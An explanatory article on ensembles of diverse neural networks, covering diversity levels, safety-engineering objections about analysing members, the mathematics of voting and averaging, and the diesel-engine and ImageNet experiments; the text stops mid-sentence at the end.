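# Ensembles of diverse neural networks: what they gain in accuracy and why their members are hard to analyse

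## What is an ensemble of diverse networks, and what is said for and against it?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of trained models, called members, and a rule that combines their outputs into one. The members are often neural networks, and engineers train each of them for the same task in a different way, for example on different data or from a different random start. The ensemble often scores better on unseen examples than any member does alone. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, trace the idea to work by Nilsson in 1965. By the 1990s, several research groups were using it to get more reliable answers from imperfect networks.

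Some safety engineers accept that ensembles score better but doubt that the better scores are worth much. A network that steers a machine or diagnoses a fault can do harm when it is wrong, and a good average test score does not show when it will be wrong.

### Networks, training and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. In the three-layer design that Sharkey and Sharkey describe, the input layer holds the numbers that describe a case, a hidden layer transforms them, and the output layer gives the answer. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products to get a total x, and passes on 1/(1 + e^−x), which lies between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the numbers from the hidden layer. Once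 the layout is fixed, the weights determine which function the network computes.

Training sets the weights, which start at random values. An algorithm called backpropagation compares the network's output for a training example with the correct answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole training set until the errors are small enough. Two runs on the same data that start from different weights generally end with different weights.

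Engineers then freeze the weights and try the network on a test set, which contains examples with known answers that they kept out of training. The test score estimates the network's generalisation, its ability to give correct outputs on new inputs. Any overlap between the training and test sets inflates this estimate. Sharkey and Sharkey note that networks are better at interpolating between training examples than at extrapolating beyond them, and that they rarely get a whole test set right.

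### Combining the outputs

The simplest rule for combining numerical outputs is to average them. With K members f₁ to f_K, the ensemble's output for an input x is (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x))/K. When the answer is a category, the usual rule is a majority vote, which outputs the answer that more than half of the members give. If two of three networks classify an engine reading as late fuel injection and the third classifies it as normal, the ensemble outputs late injection.

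Averaging just two independently trained networks can improve performance substantially, according to *NN-OpInf* (2026), which presents a method for building fast approximate simulations. In *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction*, Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara (2026) describe their winning entry in a contest to predict pressure and friction over the surface of an aircraft. Entries were scored out of 10, with half the points for overall fit and half for keeping down the largest relative error on any test simulation. One network scored 8.58 on the hidden test set. Averaging seven networks that differed only in their random start scored 8.65, and averaging twenty networks trained on five different splits of the data scored 8.81.

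Nearly all of that last rise came from the worst cases. The measure of largest error fell from 0.241 to 0.210, while the measure of overall fit rose only from 0.970 to 0.973. Salesses and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to diversity, since the seven networks had all learnt from the same data and tended to share weaknesses. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity, because the final ensemble also had more members, used every available simulation for training, and contained only the best of the forty networks the team trained.

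### How several networks can cover what one misses

Sharkey and Sharkey explain the benefit by treating the task as a complete list of possible inputs, each paired with its correct output. This list is the target function. The training set is a short extract from the list, and many functions match the extract but differ from one another on the rest. Training produces one of these functions, and nothing in the data guarantees that it is the target.

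In the Sharkeys' diagrams, a solid circle represents the target and an overlapping dashed circle represents a network's function. The training sample lies inside both. The network is right where the circles overlap and wrong where the solid circle extends beyond the dashed one. Distance in the diagrams does not represent similarity between inputs. If two more networks are added whose dashed circles miss different parts of the target, the three circles may together cover the entire test set, even though each has gaps. For every test input, at least one network would then have the right answer. An engineer who kept only the best network would lose correct answers that the other two could supply.

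Having the right answer somewhere in the group does not yet get it to the output. Suppose that on one input two of three members give the same wrong answer. The third is right, and the vote is wrong. What a vote needs is few coincident failures, meaning inputs on which two or more members are wrong together. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore grade the diversity of an ensemble in four levels:

- At Level 1 no test input defeats more than one member, so a vote among three or more members is always right.
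- At Level 2 some members fail together, but the majority is still right on every test input. This takes at least five members.
- At Level 3 some member is right on every test input, but the majority sometimes is not. A rule that gives members unequal weight may recover some of the lost answers.
- At Level 4 all members fail together on at least one input, and no choice among their answers can repair that. The ensemble may still beat its members.

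The case for ensembles rested on safety as well as accuracy from early on. The Sharkeys took the term "diversity" from software engineering, where N-version programming means writing several versions of a program, in the hope that they fail on different inputs, and letting them vote. Safety guidelines of the time recommended this kind of redundancy and diversity, and the Sharkeys proposed ensembles for safety-related jobs such as monitoring engines and diagnosing faults. In their diesel-engine experiment, two selected ensembles of three networks made no errors on either of two test sets.

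### Function and mechanism

A member's function is its mapping from every possible input to an output, and its mechanism is the series of steps inside the network that produces this mapping. Very different mechanisms can produce the same function. For example, one person can check whether a number is divisible by 9 by doing the division, while another can add up the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 9. Both methods give the same answer for every number.

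Research on comparing networks uses a similar division. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare the activity of units inside the networks. They point out that two networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar internal representations.

A test score measures a network's performance on a sample of its possible inputs. Twenty on-or-off inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a test set of 1,000 examples covers fewer than one in a thousand of them. If the test set is a random sample of the kind of inputs the network will meet in use, the score is a fair estimate of how often the network will be wrong. It does not identify which untested inputs the network will get wrong, and for a dangerous machine that can matter more than the error rate.

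The score gives no information about the mechanism. The test compares outputs with right answers, so two members with the same outputs get the same score whatever happens inside them. Diversity in the Sharkeys' sense has the same limit, since two networks with quite different weights don't count as diverse if both fail on the same test inputs.

### The objection

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, cite the Sharkeys' paper when they discuss ensembles in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003). They object in a single sentence. They grant that the results show better generalisation "over some test set", but find no ability to "analyse and determine the function performed by each member of the ensemble".

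In Sharkey and Sharkey's approach, the measured benefit of combining networks and the measured level of diversity both depend on which examples are in the test set, which they call "an admitted weakness". An ensemble at Level 1 on one test set may drop to Level 4 on another. They argue in defence that everyone who builds neural networks relies on testing, as do software engineers.

Kurd and Kelly do not accept the parallel with software. An ordinary program's code fully describes its behaviour, so engineers can analyse the code as well as run tests. A typical network's behaviour is spread across its weights in a form that nobody can interpret, so engineers have to rely on tests alone. Much of the dispute depends on this difference, because the Sharkeys' defence would be a good one if engineers could read a network roughly as they read code.

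Kurd and Kelly use "function" for the mapping from inputs to outputs. They do not think that observing more outputs would establish this mapping to the standard they want. To establish it, they look instead to analysis of the network's mechanism, meaning its structure down to single neurons and weights.

Four years later, in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) repeated the point but conceded more, accepting that ensembles had reached very low levels of error. They wrote that the work still gave no suitable safety argument, and that a prime reason was that engineers could analyse each network only as a black box, from its inputs and outputs. They added that many other methods of the time had the same limitation, so the complaint applies to neural networks in general, including ensembles. They proposed a hybrid network that holds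 explicit rules.

Kurd and Kelly do not say why the members should matter if only the combined output reaches the machine. One possible reason is that the value of a vote depends on the members not failing together. To argue that they will not do so on untested inputs, an engineer would want to know where each of them fails. But only the ensemble's final output can cause a hazard, so a proof that this output is always safe would make knowledge of the members unnecessary. The objection is therefore strongest where no such proof exists and the argument for safety rests on the members' independence.

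### What a safety case needs

The objection is based on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people making the case identify the hazards, which are situations that could harm people or the environment, and show how the design prevents or controls each one. Kurd and Kelly hold that for highly critical uses the argument must rest on analysis as well as tests.

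The evidence can be black-box or white-box. Black-box evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone. It includes test scores and sensitivity analysis, in which an engineer varies the inputs and watches how the outputs change. White-box evidence comes from the internal structure, for instance from tracing what individual neurons and weights contribute to an answer.

Kurd and Kelly set out four criteria that a network should meet before anyone relies on it in a critical role. A test score is much more relevant to some of these criteria than to others.

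| Criterion | What it requires | What an ordinary test score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mapping | The network's function matches the target function, or a part of it whose hazards are under control | A sample of the mapping |
| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | The network reproduces what it has learnt, and further learning does not spoil outputs that were right | A check at one moment, with no information about later learning |
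| Tolerance of faulty inputs | The network detects and suppresses inputs from outside the specified range, or stays in a safe state | Nothing, if the test set holds only valid inputs |
| No hazardous outputs | The output is never dangerous, whatever the input | A measure of error that takes no account of danger |

The score is most relevant to correct mapping, which is also where Kurd and Kelly insist most firmly that black-box evidence will not be enough. The other three leave more room for black-box methods. Engineers can prevent harmful later learning by freezing the weights before the network goes into use, but the network can then no longer adapt. For faulty inputs, Kurd and Kelly mention "gating networks", which pass on only data from a validated region. For hazardous outputs, they suggest monitors or fixed bounds. An engineer can add a bound without understanding the network, but a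 diagnosis within the permitted range can still be wrong.

An average can hide dangerous errors, as the aircraft contest shows. Salesses and colleagues found their largest errors in a few flight conditions that combined high speed with a steep angle of attack, where shock waves form and the airflow starts to separate from the surface. The contest's scoring rule put weight on such cases, which would have counted for very little in a plain average over all conditions.

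### Two questions

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites mixed evidence on how real the gain is. Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on data unlike the training data, although the two did about equally well on familiar data. Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that an ensemble's results on unfamiliar data mostly follow from its results on familiar data, which would mean that diversity contributes less. According to the same 2026 paper, how to produce diverse members reliably is still an open problem.

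Safety engineers have continued to raise the objection of 2003. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, name the difficulty of showing how a network reaches a conclusion as one of the main obstacles to proving it safe, and Perez Cerrolaza (2023) describes the "black box" nature of AI as among its most notorious limitations under existing safety standards. How far the objection still holds depends on what engineers can now find out about the members, and on whether they can explain or prove enough about the whole ensemble without that knowledge.

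## Why can a combination be more accurate than its members?

Ensembles gain accuracy when their members rarely fail together, and simple calculations show how large the gain can be.

### Voting with independent errors

Suppose three networks each decide whether an engine has a fault, and each is wrong on 5% of inputs. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one member does not change the chance of a mistake by another, the probabilities multiply:

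- All three members are wrong with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125.
- Two particular members are wrong and the other is right with probability 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.002375. Three such pairs exist, which gives 0.007125.

The total is 0.00725, so the vote is wrong on 0.725% of inputs, about a seventh of each member's error rate. With five such members, the vote is wrong on about 0.12%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the general formula in a study of language models that answer as a team. If each of N members is right with probability q, the vote is right with probability

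Σ C(N,k) q^k (1 − q)^(N−k), summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of N. For q above one half, the chance of a wrong vote is at most e^(−2N(q − ½)²), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows. For q below one half, voting makes things worse. Three independent members that are each right 40% of the time produce a vote that is right only 35.2% of the time. Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume (2021), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, take this condition from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions.

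The figure of 0.725% is based on the assumptions that there are only two possible answers and that every member has the same error rate. With more possible answers, two wrong members might disagree and leave no majority. But most of the improvement comes from assuming that the members' errors are independent. If the three members always failed together, the vote would be wrong on 5% of inputs, the same as each member alone.

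Training networks separately does not make their errors independent, because they learn the same task and an input that is hard for one is often hard for the rest. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes Hansen and Salamon's 1990 method of giving each network a different subset of the training data. It also cites a standard textbook by Goodfellow and others for the claim that random starting weights often make the errors of deep networks partially independent. So the calculation shows what voting could achieve under ideal conditions, and a real ensemble will usually gain less.

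### Averaging numerical predictions

For averages of numbers there is an exact result that needs no assumption about independence. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994. Let the members predict f₁ to f_N, let a be the average of their predictions, and let y be the true value. Each member's error then splits into two parts:

f_i − y = (f_i − a) + (a − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(f_i − y)² = (f_i − a)² + 2(f_i − a)(a − y) + (a − y)²

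Now take the mean over all members. The differences f_i − a add up to zero, because a is the average, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives

(a − y)² = mean of (f_i − y)² − mean of (f_i − a)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread around their own average.

Suppose three members predict 8, 11 and 14, and the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. The average prediction is 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which equals (11 − 10)².

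Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best member's. In the example, the member that predicted 11 does as well as the ensemble. If the true value were 14, the ensemble's squared error would be 15 − 6 = 9, while the member that predicted 14 would have no error. Averaging is useful partly because an engineer seldom knows in advance which member will be best on a given input.

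Averaging also does little to reduce an error that all members share. If the true value is 10 and every member predicts 5 more than before, the predictions are 13, 16 and 19. The spread is still 6, but the members' mean squared error rises to 42 and the ensemble's squared error rises to 36. Averaging now removes one seventh of the members' mean squared error, down from six sevenths.

Fortuna and Bertalanič asked language models for order-of-magnitude estimates of unfamiliar quantities. About 87% of the squared error on a logarithmic scale came from biases shared by all samples from the same model, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Most of their teams consisted of repeated samples from a single model, which probably share more bias than separately trained networks would. A team of five different models outperformed its members on these estimates, but on mathematics and science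 questions, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

### What correlated members are worth

In most real ensembles, the members' errors are partly correlated. The error correlation r is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when members always fail together.

For an input drawn at random, let X_i be 1 if member i is wrong and 0 if it is right. If every member has error rate p, each X_i has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r·p(1 − p). The fraction of members that are wrong is the mean of the X_i. To find its variance, add N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divide by N²:

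variance of the fraction wrong = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

With r = 0, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. N correlated members therefore reduce the variance as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones would. For example, fifteen members with r = 0.5 count as 15/8 independent members, or fewer than two.

| Error correlation r | 3 members count as | 15 members count as | 100 members count as | Limit for any number |
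|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of members cannot exceed 1/r, no matter how many are added. When the correlation r is 0.5, three members already provide two thirds of the maximum reduction in variance that adding members can achieve.

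A negative correlation would be even better, because each member would then tend to be right where others fail. But a variance cannot be negative, so the formula implies that r cannot fall below −1/(N − 1). Li and colleagues prove the same limit for the average correlation between members' outputs. The limit is −0.5 for three members and about −0.07 for fifteen, so large ensembles cannot consist of members that strongly compensate for one another.

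The effective number describes how much the fraction of wrong members varies from input to input. A majority vote fails when that fraction exceeds one half, and the correlation between members' errors does not determine how often this happens. Suppose three members are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and the errors of every pair have correlation r = 0.5. If all three fail together on 2.6% of inputs and otherwise fail alone, the vote is wrong on 2.6% of inputs. If almost all failures come in pairs, the vote is wrong on 7.4% of inputs, more often than any single member.

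### When voting does harm

Suppose three members answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets six right. All three are right on four questions, and exactly one is right on each of the other six.

| Questions | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 and 6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
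| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Total right | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Each member is the only one to answer two of the questions correctly, and the vote discards all six of these answers, even though this diversity looks useful.

If three members each answer six of ten questions correctly, their majority vote can get as few as four right or as many as nine. The members make twelve mistakes in total, and a wrong vote needs at least two, so the vote can be wrong on at most six questions. It does best when all three members are wrong on one question and exactly one member is wrong on each of the other nine. The members' separate scores are the same whether the vote gets four right or nine, so working out the vote's score requires a record of which mistakes coincide.

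Correct minorities are outvoted in practice too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied groups of language-model agents that each work through a problem and then vote on the answer. The agents often have similar training data, and several may follow the same faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues looked at cases in which the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. A separate model that compared the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged found the right answer in 65% of these cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% on a set of competition problems.

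Voting lost some correct answers in these cases but gained more overall. In the same experiments, a vote over several answers from one model averaged 53.2% across four benchmarks, against 48.6% for a single answer with written-out reasoning.

### Classification

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity applies to squared error and plain averages. Wood and colleagues note that people often mistakenly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. Classifiers usually need a different loss function (the rule that computes a penalty from an output and the correct answer), and the identity's replacement depends on which loss function the engineer chooses.

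Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and engineers commonly score them by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Wood and colleagues show that if an ensemble takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1, the members' mean cross-entropy exceeds the ensemble's by an amount that depends only on how much the members disagree.

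Most ensembles average the probabilities instead. Their cross-entropy is still never higher than the members' mean, but the size of the gain now depends on the correct answer as well as on the disagreement. The effect shows up with just two members, one giving class A a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5:

| Cross-entropy | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two members | 0.399 | 1.498 |
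| Ensemble, average of probabilities | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Ensemble, rescaled geometric mean | 0.288 | 1.386 |

The geometric mean lowers the loss by 0.112 whichever class is correct. The plain average lowers it by 0.043 if A is correct and by 0.294 if B is. Neither rule is better in both cases, but the geometric mean has the mathematical advantage of allowing a measure of diversity that does not depend on the correct answer.

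No such measure can exist for votes, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Wood and colleagues prove that, under any combination rule, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the correct answers. They also describe a result by Brown and Kuncheva for two classes, which separates "good" from "bad" diversity. Members that disagree with a correct vote lower the ensemble's error relative to the members' average, and members that disagree with a wrong vote raise it. In the ten-question example, the members' average error rate is 0.4. On six questions, one member in three disagrees with a wrong vote, which adds 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and gives the vote's error rate of 0.6.

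*Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) gives an upper bound on an ensemble's loss, equal to a factor α times the difference between the members' mean loss and their diversity. For squared error, α is 1 and the ensemble's loss equals the bound. For cross-entropy, α is also 1, but the ensemble's loss may be lower than the bound. For votes, α is 4, and diversity is the variance across members in whether they are wrong on an input, averaged over inputs.

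The factor of 4 makes the bound weak for small ensembles. Three independent members with an error rate of 5% have a diversity of about 0.032, so the bound on the vote's error is 4 × (0.05 − 0.032), or about 7.3%. The vote's actual error is 0.725%. Because the bound is higher than the members' error rate, it cannot be used here to show that voting helps.

### Diversity and accuracy

All of these formulas subtract, or can subtract, diversity from the members' average loss, but changes that increase diversity often increase the average loss as well. Making the members as different as possible therefore may not produce the most accurate ensemble.

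The example with a true value of 10 shows that an increase in the members' error can cancel the benefit of greater diversity. If the predictions change from 8, 11 and 14 to 5, 11 and 17, the spread rises from 6 to 24. The members' mean squared error also rises by 18, from 7 to 25, so the ensemble's squared error stays at 1.

The members' accuracy also limits how diverse they can be. Ortega and colleagues prove that diversity, as they define it, cannot exceed the members' mean loss. As the members become more accurate, they make fewer mistakes and so have less room to differ.

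Li and colleagues derive a related limit from the correlations among the members' outputs. Suppose there are five members and two equally common classes, and each member is equally accurate on both classes. If the members' outputs have an average correlation of zero, their average accuracy cannot exceed about 72%. For an average accuracy of 95%, the average correlation must be at least 0.76. Much of this correlation is harmless, because accurate members agree whenever they are all right. Five members with 95% accuracy and independent errors would have outputs correlated at 0.81. Low correlation between outputs is therefore a poor goal in itself, and the correlation between errors is more relevant.

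Wood and colleagues describe the balance in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions from many possible training runs, and variance measures how much the predictions scatter between runs. For losses with an exact identity, they show that

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

where noise is the part of the error that no model could avoid. If all the members are of the same kind, diversity cannot exceed the average variance. Adding more of them can cancel the variance but does not reduce the bias. Combining sufficiently different kinds of model can reduce the bias too.

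In one experiment, Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks, with 20 hidden units each, and ensembles of larger networks, with 100, on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the ensembles of larger networks did better because the individual networks had lower bias and variance.

They also tested whether diversity predicts how much an ensemble gains over its members, using decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests on the input. When they varied only the number of trees, diversity accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the gain. When they kept ten trees and varied their depth, it accounted for only about 59%, because deeper trees also have different bias and variance. Diversity is therefore a better guide to the effect of adding similar members than to the choice between different designs.

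### Does an ensemble only imitate a larger network?

An engineer could train one bigger network instead of combining several. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble offers anything that the bigger network does not. They trained four networks of the same design on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared their average with a single network four times as wide. They scored both with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity also holds for this score.

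The ensemble and the wide network scored almost the same, about 0.084 on the ordinary test set and 0.210 on a newly collected set of harder photographs (lower is better). They also improved on the single small network on much the same images. Their gains had a correlation of 0.81 across images in the ordinary set and 0.76 in the harder set, as high as we would expect between two ensembles of equal quality.

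Abe and colleagues then tested whether diversity gives ensembles extra protection on unfamiliar data. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when they combined networks of different designs.

This weakens the early case for ensembles as a form of redundancy, since diversity gave no protection in these tests beyond what a better single network would give. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because it is not always straightforward to train a single network that matches an ensemble. They limit their conclusions to neural networks.

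Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which the hidden units keep random weights and training sets only the output weights. A model with more hidden units than training examples is overparameterised and can fit every example exactly. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction, at every input, as one infinitely wide model. The predictions of a finite ensemble are also very likely to be close to those of a single model with the same total number of parameters.

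An average of several random-feature models can be more accurate than its members partly because it combines all their hidden units. It is a weighted sum of those units, so one wide model containing them all could compute the same function. Overparameterised members each match the training data exactly, so their average does too, as does the wide model. Members with too few units cannot match the data exactly. Averaging them typically has a smoothing effect, similar to a penalty on large weights, which gives the ensemble a further advantage.

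In experiments on house prices, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of small models differed substantially from one very wide model, and that the difference shrank once each member had more units than there were training examples. The pattern was the same but less sharp in fully trained neural networks. Random-feature models cannot fully explain how neural networks behave, so the proof is not conclusive for real ensembles. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from the small networks of the 1990s to large modern ones.

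In the models that Dern and colleagues analyse, disagreement between members measures how far a member's prediction typically is from that of an infinitely wide model. Agreement therefore suggests that a bigger model would give the same answer, which may still be wrong. Engineers often interpret disagreement differently, as a sign that the training data contained too little information about an input.

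Whether an ensemble can beat a larger network seems to depend on what limits training. In 2020, *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* reported that splitting one wide network into several thinner ones improved results once the memory budget was large enough. The strongest evidence that an ensemble can beat a larger network comes from language models with a fixed amount of training text and unlimited computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that the loss of a single model would approach 3.43 as the model grew, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as it gained members. The proposed explanation is that when several features of the data can each lead to the right answer, a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained members learn different ones.

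An ensemble can lose its advantage when computing power is limited. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), adding a second member is worthwhile only above a threshold of computing power, which rises almost fourfold whenever the amount of data doubles. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles with larger single models trained with the same total computing power. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

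Whether an ensemble beats a single model also depends on how large the single model is allowed to be. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), with the data fixed, widening a single model worked better on small budgets and ensembling worked better on large ones. But when the comparison included much wider single models, the widest beat ensembles of up to 32 narrower members on large budgets.

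## Which differences in training make networks fail on different inputs?

Engineers can influence how often an ensemble's members fail together only by how they design, train and select them. Some differences in training affect which inputs a network fails on far more than others do.

### What engineers can vary

N-version programming, the software technique behind the idea of diversity, often fell short of its aim. In 1986 Knight and Leveson found that separate teams of programmers still tended to make similar errors, because they misunderstood the same parts of the task. Hiring several teams was also expensive. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that networks are much cheaper to vary. An engineer can change:

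- the initial weights
- the settings of the training process, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights
- the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of units
- the learning objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise
- the training data
- the input sensors, if different measurements can each support the same diagnosis.

Sharkey and Sharkey expected differences in training data to matter most. They argued that the training examples largely determine the function a network learns, so two networks that have learnt the same examples will probably fail on the same inputs. In experiments they published with Neary in 1995, networks with different initial weights differed in how long they took to learn and in whether they learnt the training set, but those that did learn it generalised in the same way.

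They were sceptical of methods that draw several random samples from one collection of data. Networks trained on different samples can learn the same function, and smaller samples usually produce less accurate networks, which have more failures that can coincide. If two networks fail independently on 0.5% of inputs each, they fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. If they fail independently on 50% each, they fail together on 25%.

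The Sharkeys preferred methods that change the content of the training data. One is boosting, in which earlier networks filter the examples that later networks learn from, though this needs a lot of data. Another is to train each network on readings from a different sensor, and a third is to distort the inputs in several ways.

### Selecting members by their failures

Whatever method they use, engineers can train more networks than they need and keep a group whose failures rarely coincide. The four levels of diversity help them choose this group. They range from Level 1, where no failures coincide, to Level 4, where some inputs make every member fail. Sharkey and Sharkey also use the levels to choose a rule for combining the members' outputs, and suggest that an ensemble at Level 3 may benefit from another model that learns how to combine them.

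Removing members can improve an ensemble's level. Suppose networks A, B and C each fail on different inputs, and D and E fail on exactly the same inputs as A. With all five, the majority vote is wrong wherever A fails, although B and C are right there, so the ensemble is at Level 3. Without D and E, it is at Level 1. An ensemble at Level 4 stays there however many members are removed, because if all the members fail on an input, so do those that remain.

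A pool of 243 networks contains more than 2.3 million groups of three, so checking every group takes a lot of work. The Sharkeys therefore start by calculating the error correlation of each pair on a test set. Pairs with a correlation near zero are good candidates, and the Sharkeys then find a third network that shares few or no failures with the pair.

### The diesel-engine experiment

The Sharkeys tried these ideas on diagnosing faults in a ship's diesel engine. A skilled marine engineer normally looks for such faults by comparing diagrams of the engine's behaviour with ideal ones. The researchers wanted a network that could check every engine cycle and give an immediate warning, because an undetected combustion fault can grow until the engine breaks down.

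The data came from MERLIN, a simulator that earlier work had found to match a real engine closely. The simulator produced examples of late fuel injection, early fuel injection and ideal combustion. The networks had to distinguish these three conditions using cylinder pressure, cylinder temperature or both.

For each of the three types of input, the team made nine training sets of 150 examples, with 50 from each class and no overlap between sets. They paired every training set with each of nine sets of initial weights and trained one network per pair, which gave 3 × 9 × 9 = 243 networks. They kept back one test set of 314 examples and another of 100. On the larger one, the networks averaged 98.33% accuracy with pressure data, 98.15% with temperature data and 98.45% with both. The pressure networks ranged from 96.8% to 99.4%.

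The correlations between failures on this test set depended strongly on what had varied:

| What differed | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, with pressure data | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Training set, with pressure data | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Sensor: pressure and temperature | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Sensor: pressure and both combined | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| Sensor: temperature and both combined | −0.01 | 0.77 |

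For the different training sets, the paper's text gives a maximum correlation of 0.871, but its table includes a value of 0.902. Across the three sensor comparisons, about 75% of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero. The proportion was highest for pressure against temperature (68 out of 81), where the two groups of networks shared no measurements.

These correlations are coarse because a network with 98.33% accuracy fails on only about five of 314 examples. For two networks with five failures each, the correlation is −0.02 if they share none and 0.19 if they share one. In the sensor comparisons, each value also summarises networks with nine different starts rather than describing one pair. But the gap between initial weights and sensors is much too large for a single shared failure to explain.

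Using the correlations as a guide, the team found three networks with different types of input, no two of which failed on the same example in the first test set. Their majority vote was therefore right on all 314 examples. Because the team had selected the networks for their results on that set, the real check was the second test set, where the vote was right on all 100 examples.

Such groups are easy to find when the networks' errors are nearly independent. If three networks each fail on five of 314 examples, independently of one another, there is about a 78% chance that no two fail on the same example. Such groups are much harder to find among networks that differ only in their initial weights, because those networks failed on nearly the same examples.

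A second ensemble used pressure data alone. One network learnt from the original readings and was right on 99.3% of the first test set. Another learnt from the hidden-unit activity of a separate network trained to reproduce its own input, and scored 98.1%. The third learnt from readings passed through a network with random, untrained weights, and scored 95.7%. No two of the three failed on the same input in either test set, so their majority vote was always right.

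The team had chosen these two distortions from a larger number, many of which produced data that a network could not learn or left the failures closely correlated with those of the original network. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore recommend using different sensors where possible and distorted inputs otherwise, with testing and selection in both cases. All the data came from one simulator, so the results cannot show whether the networks would share failures caused by a mistake in the simulation.

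### A larger test with 82 image models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) reached a similar conclusion about data in a much larger study, *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They collected or trained 82 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They compared each model with the same base model, a ResNet-50, which is a common type of network. It classifies about 76.5% of the test images correctly.

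They sorted the models by how much their training differed from the base model's. The smallest change was a new random start, followed by different settings, a different architecture, a different learning objective and a different dataset. Each category could also include the smaller changes, since a new architecture, for example, often needs new settings.

For every pair of models, they measured the share of test images that exactly one of the two got right. On these images, the ensemble has a right answer available but still has to choose it. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, the main analysis included only models that were right on 74% to 78% of images.

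| Main difference from the base model | Models in the main analysis | Only one of the two was right | Accuracy of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Settings | 26 | 8.5% to 11.3% | 76.7% to 77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3% to 14.7% | 77.5% to 79.7% |
| Learning objective | 2 | 12.5% to 12.8% | 77.9% to 78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5% to 23.0% | 79.7% to 83.4% |

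The best partner was ALIGN, which was trained to match images from the web with their accompanying text. It classified 75.5% of the images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. Combining it with the base model raised accuracy to 83.4%, nearly seven points above the better of the two models alone.

These figures can be turned into error correlations. If two models have the same error rate p, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of inputs, the correlation between their errors is

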